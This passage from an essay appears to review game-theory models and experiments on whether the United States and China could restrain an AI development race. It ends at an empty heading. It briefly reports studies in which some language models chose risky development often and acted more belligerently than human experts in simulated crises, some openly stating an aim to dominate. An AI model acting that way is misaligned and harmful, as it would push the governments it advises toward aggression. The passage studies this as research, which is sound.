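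The bargain also needs high stakes in this example. If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to make concessions to avoid one. If the everyday benefits of each discovery are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out even without a bargain. If they are very large, the two sides won't both cooperate at any gap.

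The gap between the United States and China may be too small for this bargain, judging by how quickly DeepSeek responded to o1. A country that close to the leader would have to give up a real chance of winning. Countries further behind have less to give up, but the leader has less reason to bargain with them.

### Taking the knowledge and racing anyway

A laggard could accept the leader's discoveries and continue its research in secret. If the research went well, the laggard might win the race. If it went badly, the laggard would still receive the leader's older discoveries and never fall further behind.

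Stafford and Trager find that secret research sometimes benefits the laggard, and a leader that expects it will refuse the bargain. But the laggard has to fund the research, can't openly use what it finds, and may cause an accident that reveals the work. When accidents are likely or very harmful, or the decisive discovery is probably far off, the laggard does better to comply even if the leader can't monitor it at all. The bargain therefore becomes harder to sustain as the end of the race approaches.

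The leader can cheat too, by hiding discoveries it should have shared. The two states could agree that the leader will share one discovery every few periods. But an unlucky leader might have nothing to share, and the laggard couldn't tell bad luck from cheating.

Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays money but keeps its discoveries to itself, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer compete, and then the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still can. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Letting the laggard use the leader's AI over the internet would probably have the same weakness as paying it, since the leader could cut off access at any time.

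### How well the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits

Stafford and Trager model the bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo the bomb. The IAEA passes on much of the technical knowledge and checks that members aren't building bombs.

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. American intelligence had thought some of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final text of 1968 commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. This looks like the Goldilocks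 effect, in which some laggards were close enough to a bomb that the leaders made concessions, but most were far enough behind to accept the treaty.

The evidence that shared technology produced this restraint is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. After that, most suppliers helped only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and some countries joined to get that help. Others had American protection and less need for a bomb. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the United States meant the treaty as an exchange, since it also helped some countries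 that did not join.

The treaty also differs from the model because the bomb already existed, so nobody was racing to invent it. More importantly for AI, the two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, were on the same side of the bargain. The treaty limited other countries, while these two went on adding warheads for most of the next two decades. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China jointly offering AI knowledge to other countries than for either persuading the other to stop.

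### Gifts between potential enemies

Even with no race to win, a leader may withhold technology that would make both countries richer. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this in two stages. First, the leader decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept it. Each country then divides its resources between weapons and consumer goods. Each keeps its own goods if there is peace, but if there is a conflict, they divide all the goods in proportion to their weapons.

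Suppose that conflict is certain and that the leader can produce 100 units in total. If the laggard can produce only 5, it spends everything on weapons, and the leader ends up with 64 units of goods. If the leader shared its technology, each country could produce 100, and each would spend half of that on weapons and end up with 50 units of goods. The two countries' combined goods would rise from 82 to 100, but the leader would lose 14, so it refuses to share. If the laggard can already produce 40, the leader ends up with 35 if it doesn't share and 50 if it does, so it shares. Under the same equations, the leader shares whenever the laggard can already produce more than 12.5.

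A laggard that can't make full use of the technology has to start closer to the leader before the leader will share. If it could reach only 60 per cent of the leader's productivity, it would need to start above 22.5. The leader is more willing to share when peace is more likely.

The laggard always accepts this technology, which has both civilian and military uses, but it may refuse one that improves only civilian production. With a purely civilian technology, the laggard gives up more goods for each weapon it builds, so it arms less, while the leader arms more because there is more to seize. A lagging government might distrust AI safety methods for a similar reason if adopting them meant taking researchers away from the effort to catch up.

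Camacho and colleagues test the theory with international patents from 1995 to 2018. When sanctions were in force between two countries, fewer patents went from the leader to the laggard if the gap between them was wide, and more did if the laggard already had more patents. These results agree with the model, but patents are a weak measure of willingness to share, since companies usually file them abroad to stop others from using their inventions. The model also implies that leaders withhold technology mainly from countries far behind, whereas the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, its nearest competitor. Those restrictions would be easier to explain if the model included a race that one side could win.

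### Publishing for everyone

A developer can also publish its work, which makes it available to every competitor at once. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) assumes that each developer cares only about its position relative to its best competitor. Publishing brings the developer bug fixes, improvements and recruits from the wider community, but competitors can use the work too. A developer therefore publishes if it gains more than its best competitor does. For example, a developer that gains 3 from publishing will publish if its best competitor gains 1, but not if that competitor gains 5.

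Developers that are far behind have more reason to publish, because the leaders have little to learn from them. A leader's work usually teaches its competitors more. But a method that only lowers risk barely changes anyone's position, so even a leader could publish it for a small gain in reputation. Publishing would also make the leader safer from its competitors' accidents, a benefit the model leaves out. But a leader that hopes to trade knowledge for restraint has a reason to wait, because laggards don't need to promise anything for a method that is already public.

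## Can future dealings keep rivals to a norm?

A country that can choose only once risks only what cheating could lose it in that race. But governments deal with each other for decades, and one that cheats now may find that nobody will cooperate with it later. Since no court can enforce a promise between great powers, the fear of losing future cooperation may be the main reason they keep to a norm.

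### How repetition makes restraint pay

Suppose two countries play the original prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4. After each round, they play another with probability δ. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, showing restraint until the other side races and then racing forever.

A country that always restrains gets 3 per round, or 3/(1 − δ) on average over the whole game. If it races, it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is better when δ is above one third. That threshold is the one-round gain from cheating (4 − 3) divided by the drop in payoff once the other side stops restraining (4 − 1). *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment with people and AI players, uses the same formula. Its payoffs give a threshold of 0.35, and its chance of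 another round, δ, is 0.8, so cooperation is possible.

The folk theorem generalises this result. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a well-known version: sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could limit it to. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies the theorem to AI governance, notes that players must also detect and punish cheating well enough.

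Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Restraint also fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a country after that round, so both countries race in it. They then have no future cooperation to lose by racing in the round before, so they race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

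### When one country can win for good

The arrival of AGI might be such a last round. Abraham and colleagues point out that it happens only once, which the usual theory of repeated games doesn't account for. If the winner gains a decisive advantage, the loser can no longer punish the winner for cheating. If Arbel and Tokson are right that no lead in AI lasts, there will be later rounds and the folk theorem still applies.

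Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their model to a race that might end in any round. With probability p, nobody develops AGI in a given round and the race continues. Otherwise one country does, and the payoffs are the same as in the single-choice model. Each round without AGI also brings the countries an interim payoff from less advanced AI. This is C for each if both restrain, D for each if both race, and F for a country that races alone. Under grim trigger, restraint is stable when

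c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D)

The left side is how much better mutual restraint is than mutual racing, over the whole race. The right side is what a cheat gains in the one round before its rival responds. The cheat gains g if AGI arrives in that round and F − D otherwise.

Suppose g = 1.6 and c = 1, so a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. Let C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 1.5, and let a country that restrains alone get 0. The condition then holds when p is above about 0.41, which means the countries expect the race to last more than about 1.7 rounds. The table uses the earlier values of 10 for first place and 2 for second.

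| Chance that the race continues (p) | Restrain throughout | Race and be punished | Race and never be punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

The last column comes from a version of the model without punishment, in which each country picks one course and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Restraint is then stable only if

[(1 − p)/p](g − c) < C − F

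In the example, the left side is always positive and the right side is −0.5, so restraint fails at every p, including 0.8. A longer race makes cheating more tempting, because the cheating country receives the higher interim payoff for longer. So the threat of punishment is what keeps the countries to restraint in this example, and a long race helps only because it leaves time to carry out the threat.

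The threatened response has to come quickly. By the same equations, if the rival takes one extra round to notice that it alone has been showing restraint, the threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.67.

Grim trigger also depends on C being larger than D, which is doubtful. Two countries that race will probably have better AI products in the meantime than two that hold back. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), mutual racing yields 2 per round and mutual restraint only 1, and racing becomes worse overall only because the risk of losing everything builds up. If C and D were swapped in the RAND example, no value of p would be high enough for grim trigger to work.

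Finally, Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed but acknowledge that it may change as the technology advances. If both governments could foresee a date after which p would stay below the threshold, they would expect to race from then on whatever happened. The threat of a future race would then deter neither government from racing in the round before that date, and the same reasoning would rule out restraint in each earlier round, as it does when the last round is known. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive therefore helps cooperation, which could suffer if experts suddenly agreed that AGI was two years away.

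### When would competitors stop?

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two competitors would stop voluntarily. The players in their model are firms, but they suggest it may also fit the United States and China.

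Each firm improves its technology at the same steady speed until it stops, and it can never start again. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The chance of disaster at any moment depends on the leading firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profits.

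A firm wants to continue work while the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the risk of a disaster that would wipe them out. If another month of work would raise profits by 3 per cent but carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the firm would rather stop, as long as its rival stopped too.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race can't go past the level at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed at that same level. Suppose both firms reach this ceiling and one stops. The other sees this and now prefers to stop as well. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping first, and because both know this, neither goes further. The race also has a floor, because the leading firm always gets at least as far as it would have gone if its rival had never started.

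Even with perfect information about each other, firms may reach the ceiling and stop racing only after they have run most of the risk. In one of the paper's examples, the disaster rate starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, both stop after 1.0 units, by which time the chance of a disaster is 22 per cent. If the more advanced firm wins a larger share, the leading firm stops after between 1.9 and 3.5 units, when the chance of a disaster is between 44 and 78 per cent.

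### When a stop is hard to see

*Racing to Ruin* next supposes that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and its rival's work could still cause a disaster that ruins both. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until a disaster happens.

It may take a very long delay in news to make the firms race forever. In the paper's main example, the chance of a disaster in the first unit of time is 63 per cent. Measured in units of a firm's current profits, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does 0.74. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. With a shorter delay, both firms always stop eventually. Each would still prefer to stop second, so they may go past the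 ceiling while waiting for each other, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

These firms know their rival is rational, but a government may fear that its rival is determined to win no matter what. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a "crazy" type that never stops. The table gives the results for the same example with an average delay of 2 units.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens between rational firms |
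|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until there is a disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race |
| Above 17% | Each is willing to stop first if the other seems likely to hold out |

A firm needs more trust to stop first than to stop at the same moment as its rival. If it stops first, even a rational rival will keep going until it notices.

Even trust above 17 per cent doesn't make the firms safe. If each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is rational, two rational firms race forever at most 4 per cent of the time. But both are rational in only a quarter of cases, and in the rest at least one crazy firm races until disaster. The percentages in the table are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever in this example, and rivals with less to gain from stopping would need more trust.

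Faster news can make things worse. Suppose the chance that the rival is rational is 8.3 per cent. If the average delay in news is longer than about 2.3 units, the firms can stop together. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With delays this short, a firm loses little by racing on until it sees that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Below 0.56 units, news travels fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first. If the chance that the rival is rational is under 4.7 per cent, no delay is short enough for a firm to take that risk.

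The assumption that the danger ends with development also matters. An advanced AI system might stay dangerous for as long as it exists, because people could misuse it or it could escape control. Fudenberg and Koh show that whether firms stop then depends on how fast the risk is growing. Firms would stop if another step made the future much more dangerous, but a severe, constant risk wouldn't stop them, since they would face it anyway. Firms that already live with a high risk may even race for longer because they have less of a future to protect.

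### Slowing down instead of stopping

If a firm could restart after stopping, the ceiling would no longer apply, because a rival's threat to resume could either prolong the race or end it sooner. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed whenever they like. The paper responds to Amodei's September 2026 proposal to "pace the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. The paper asks whether firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government making them.

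Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, v, between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Two firms are "pacing" when both develop at speed v.

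When the disaster rate is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on how that rate compares with two thresholds. The first is (1 − v)(α − β), which is how much faster the firms' profits grow if both race instead of pacing. Below it, both firms prefer racing, and they can't sustain pacing. The second is (1 − v)α, a firm's gain from its own extra speed alone. Above it, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival always races. Between the thresholds, pacing and racing are both equilibria.

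Faster safety research lowers both thresholds because the firms give up less by keeping to its pace. With α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 when safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine tenths of that speed.

The middle range matches the RAND model's coordination game, but the two models differ outside it. In the RAND model, a country always does better to race if its rival is racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so the leader can sometimes make itself safer by slowing down alone.

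Their results also differ when the risk is low. In RAND's model, the countries can be stuck in a race that both would like to avoid. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when progress is visible and the disaster rate can't exceed the second threshold, grim trigger can sustain pacing whenever pacing is better for both firms than racing. When grim trigger can't sustain pacing, both firms prefer to race. But the firms count only their own profits, so everyone else might be much worse off.

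The difference comes from how quickly a rival can respond. In the RAND model, a country that cheats races alone for a full round, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model its rival reacts at once. If the rounds in the RAND model were very short, the gain from cheating would shrink to almost nothing, and restraint would hold there too as long as countries preferred it to mutual racing. So how quickly a country can react may determine whether it faces a prisoner's dilemma.

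The paper's version with hidden systems confirms this, because the rival can never close a lead built in secret. The table shows how long firms can hide a new system before pacing fails, according to the paper's equations. The values assume the same α and β, safety research at half speed and a discount rate of 3. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to advance by one unit.

| Disaster rate when ahead of safety research | Longest hidden period that allows pacing |
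|---|---|
| 0.4 | None, because both firms prefer to race |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Any length |

Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater, because a firm that cheats also risks being ruined by its own system. Shorter hidden periods always help pacing in this model. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could tempt firms to wait for proof, but here neither firm has to move first, because they start out pacing together and both know it.

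This version also assumes that a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. That seems unrealistic for AI, since companies use their unreleased models to do research. If a hidden system helped its owner build the next one faster, cheating would be more attractive than the table implies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work, which would shorten the time a system stays hidden. Rival governments would find such access much harder to accept.

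### What the first evolutionary models found

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) addressed some of these questions earlier with a different method. In its model, developers copy others who are doing well rather than working out their best strategy, so successful strategies spread through a population. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1, while careless ones move faster but risk a setback that makes them lose everything. Both earn a little in each round from their current products, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

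When the finish is near, the outcome depends on the chance of a setback. If careless developers move at speed 1.5, caution spreads by itself when that chance is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were careful. Below 33 per cent, carelessness is better for the developers as a group.

Han and colleagues also included developers who reciprocate, starting out careful and then copying the other side's last move. This strategy is very good at spreading cooperation in many repeated games, but it made no difference in a short race, because the careless developer wins the prize anyway and copying its behaviour afterwards doesn't take the prize away. Grim trigger has the same weakness when p is low.

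Detection was a weak deterrent for a similar reason. A developer caught being careless loses its product income for that round. In a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, a careless developer facing a careful one earns the equivalent of 150 per round from the prize and at most 2.4 from its products, so even certain detection would barely reduce its incentive to be careless. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so detection and reciprocity both discourage carelessness. Han and colleagues found that strict monitoring in such long races could suppress risks worth taking.

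Punishment works better when it comes before the race ends. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers who can slow down a careless rival by also slowing themselves. If the prize is large and the sanction is strong enough to halt both sides, caution spreads wherever it benefits everyone. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would be an extreme sanction of this kind. But sanctions also stop useful work when the risk is low, and *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that developers seldom have enough data to estimate the risk early on. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoid this problem in several of the cases studied.

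*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found that carelessness spreads less when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, which suggests that a norm could spread from a few influential companies. This doesn't transfer easily to two governments, because a population of developers can learn by copying one another over many races, whereas the United States and China may have only one decisive race and nobody else's result to copy.

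### A norm with no inspectors

Suppose the United States and China adopt an AI norm backed only by their reputations. By RAND's figures, it could hold if the race had several rounds left and each side noticed violations quickly. Violations of a norm about released models might be noticed quickly, because a rival's experts can test a public model within days. A norm about training would be much weaker, because a secret training run may become visible only once it has produced something decisive. Any such norm would also weaken as AGI came closer, when the countries would need it most.

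The results on stopping suggest that a norm should name a moment, or a level of capability, at which both sides stop, because stopping first and hoping the other side follows requires more trust. But reports of a stop are always true in *Racing to Ruin*, whereas a real government could announce that it had stopped and continue in secret. Without inspectors, each side might reasonably wait for better evidence, which keeps both sides racing in the model.

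If the norm is to slow down, the hidden period is the time between building a system and letting others see it. Governments could shorten it by encouraging companies to describe their most capable unreleased models, but each government would have to believe that the other's companies had left nothing out. If one side hid a system for long enough, it would be too late for the other to act on its threat to race.

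A country with a bad reputation can also lose trade or cooperation on other matters. As with product income in the evolutionary models, that loss could discourage cheating in a long contest but would seem trivial compared with a decisive victory. It would also matter only if the winner still needed something from the loser. The bargain that Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled avoids this problem because the country that is behind stays close enough to resume racing.

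A norm is easiest to keep when neither side gains much by breaking it. The 2024 promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons may last even though neither country can check whether the other is keeping it, because neither has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. A promise to hold back the most capable AI models would be far more tempting to break.

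## How do people and AI models behave when they play the race?

People don't always respond to temptation as a model predicts, so Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to race against each other online. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes the results.

### Racing for a bonus

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 people finished the task. Their average age was 28, and 44 per cent were from South Africa. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 depending on how they played.

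Each pair of players played two companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They also earned points, worth £2 per 100. If both chose safe development they got 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe development they got 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the two split if they were level.

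Unsafe choices were dangerous only for a player who won or tied. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and a setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds ran half that risk. Each player could see the other's last move, points, progress and accumulated risk, but the two could not talk or make an agreement.

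### What the models predict

The table shows the average points for players who make the same choice in every round. The last two columns compare a prediction with what people did from the second round on. The prediction comes from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt an evolutionary model of this race where successful strategies spread.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by people |
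|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 2% | 56% |

A player who is always safe against an unsafe rival gets only 5.4 points. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, unsafe development is therefore better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player who had to choose one course for the whole race would be in a coordination game. By the same reasoning as in the RAND model, for safe development to be the better choice, the player would need to believe the rival was at least 68 per cent likely to stay safe when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 3 per cent likely when it is 90 per cent.

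Players can change course during the race, however, which creates another temptation. Suppose one player is always safe and the other makes a single unsafe move in the first of nine rounds. The second player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize instead of sharing it. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the move carries a risk of about 7 per cent and raises the player's average earnings from 59 to 103. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it raises them to 99. A winner-takes-all race is hard to restrain because such a small violation can be enough to win it. Always choosing safety is therefore never an equilibrium, and a safe player has to be ready to retaliate.

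When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the best strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points over nine rounds. The rival wins the race but averages 11.8, because the setback usually wipes out the prize.

### What people did

People's choices were far from this pattern, with fewer unsafe choices than predicted at the two lower levels of risk and far more at the highest. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no real difference to their choices, although it should have made restraint much easier to justify.

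The higher rate at 10 per cent may not mean much either. The researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Once they adjusted for nationality, age and similar differences, the effect of the lower risk was no longer statistically significant. Their evolutionary model fitted people's choices best when success had almost no influence on which strategies spread, so the payoffs seem to explain little of what people did.

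The rival's previous move explained more. For a player who was about level in the race, had just chosen safety and had an even chance of choosing unsafe development next, that chance rose to about 65 per cent if the rival had just made an unsafe move. Many people also began with an unsafe move. Copying then works against safety, because two players who copy each other tend to continue as they started.

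The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safety, being one step further behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 per cent. This result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. After making an unsafe move, players who were ahead seem to have been slightly more likely than those behind to make another. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since players get ahead by making unsafe moves.

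Fernández Domingos and Han found both effects by exploring the data afterwards, so somebody should test them in a new experiment before a government relies on them. The data did not support either of the two main predictions they had registered in advance, that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60 and that people who liked risky gambles would make more unsafe choices. The influence of the rival's last move is the more believable of the two effects, because it is larger and many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have found the same thing.

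### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. People were in between, at 56 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were fairly cautious, at 22 and 33 per cent.

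The models also reacted to risk in different ways. These are the rates of unsafe choice for five of them:

| Model | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its overall rate of unsafe choices was 33 per cent, which suggests that it also stayed safe at the middle level, where two safe players get 59 points each and two unsafe players get only 27 each. Both playing safe is the better of the two outcomes in this coordination game, and most pairs of people did not reach it. But the model was playing a copy of itself, which makes coordination unusually easy,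 and rival governments do not think exactly alike.

GPT-5.4-nano played quite differently from people, although their overall rates were similar, at 54 per cent and 56 per cent respectively. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. People's play also varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, they found people in all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A researcher who used one of these models in place of human players would miss most of that variety.

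It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent about expected payoffs. Its choices also depended on the story used to present the game, even when the rules and payoffs were the same. It never chose unsafe development in a story about technology companies, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories.

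Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk. Models given the boldest description made unsafe choices more often than those given the most cautious one, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk, by contrast, were almost unrelated to how they played.

### More than two companies

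Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily as competitors were added, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that danger did in their model.

These figures are a poor test of that prediction because adding companies also changes the payoffs. Under the game's formula, if every company chooses safety, each earns 1 point per round with two companies, a third of a point with three, and nothing with four. With five, each loses 0.2 points per round. If a model took more risks in a larger race, the reason could be the number of rivals or that safety had become unprofitable.

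Position in the race affected GPT-5-nano's choices but had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano's. With no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when it was in the lead and 33 per cent when it was in last place. When instructed to be bold, it did so 63 per cent of the time in the lead and 50 per cent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurred because the companies that had already made the most unsafe moves were in the lead.

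### AI models as advisers in a crisis

Pham and colleagues don't discuss whether governments should take advice from such models, but *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tests models in simulated nuclear crises, raises the worry that AI advisers might recommend aggression. It cites earlier research in which language models given a US-China crisis scenario were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

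In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), some models were also much more belligerent than others. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The reasons they gave for attacking included fear that the other side would strike first, the same fear that leads a government to race in a coordination game. When they could communicate, they often made up informal rules and appealed to their record of cooperation, but some said openly that they meant to dominate. If a government asked one of these models about a rival's intentions, the advice might therefore depend more on which model it chose, or how it worded the question, than on the rival.

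### Simulated crises with human players

Exercises in which people play governments are closer to real rivalry between nations, though their results are much harder to measure. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that began in 2018, gives players the roles of states such as the United States and China and of companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements and then had trouble making them hold. Protecting AI systems from theft was another recurring problem. These lessons are the facilitators' impressions, so they are not a reliable basis for estimating how likely cooperation is.

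Theft, like the leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe, makes racing less attractive, which could help cooperation. But a government that fears theft also has more reason to hide its work, and its rival then can't tell whether it is keeping an agreement.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers and others. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants advised the American president. They first heard that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

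Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. This pattern agrees with the RAND model. Participants were also unsure how much to believe the Chinese timetable or the company's claim, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly.

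### Would governments behave like this?

The online experiment is weak evidence about states. Its players were individuals pretending to run companies, with a few pounds at stake. A government has advisers, domestic rivals and far more to lose. The RAND exercises seem to draw on more suitable people. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another set of ten, whose 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and other experts. Participants in these exercises still didn't have to live with the results. But real officials might not deliberate more carefully. In the China scenario, participants who thought that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended aggressive responses, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

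I think the kind of danger is a bigger problem than the size of the stakes, because a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner.

A player in the game could escape the disaster by finishing second. In most models of the AI race, and probably in reality, a disaster would hurt the loser too. People's indifference to the difference between 60 and 90 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how governments would treat a danger they both faced.

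The experiment was also far more transparent than any real contest between states. Each player saw everything the other did with a one-round delay, yet more than half of all choices were unsafe. This suggests that openness alone may not produce restraint. But two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones, and players had no way to make a deal, so the experiment can't show what people would do under an agreement.

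The tendency to respond to a rival's last move seems the result most likely to hold for real governments, since governments in the Cold War arms races also reacted to what they thought the other side was doing. If governments behave this way, visible restraint by one of them might do more to slow a race than another warning about the danger. The RAND exercise can't show whether China would respond to such restraint, because every participant was advising the American president.

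## How much monitoring would keep nations to a limit?

The players in the online race saw each other's every move at no cost, but governments would have to pay for inspectors, audits and sensors, and would still miss some violations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring two rivals would need to keep to a pause in AI development, and whether they would pay for it.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Under the agreement, both stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. Either can break the pause by secretly continuing development while the other complies.

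### What a secret advance is worth

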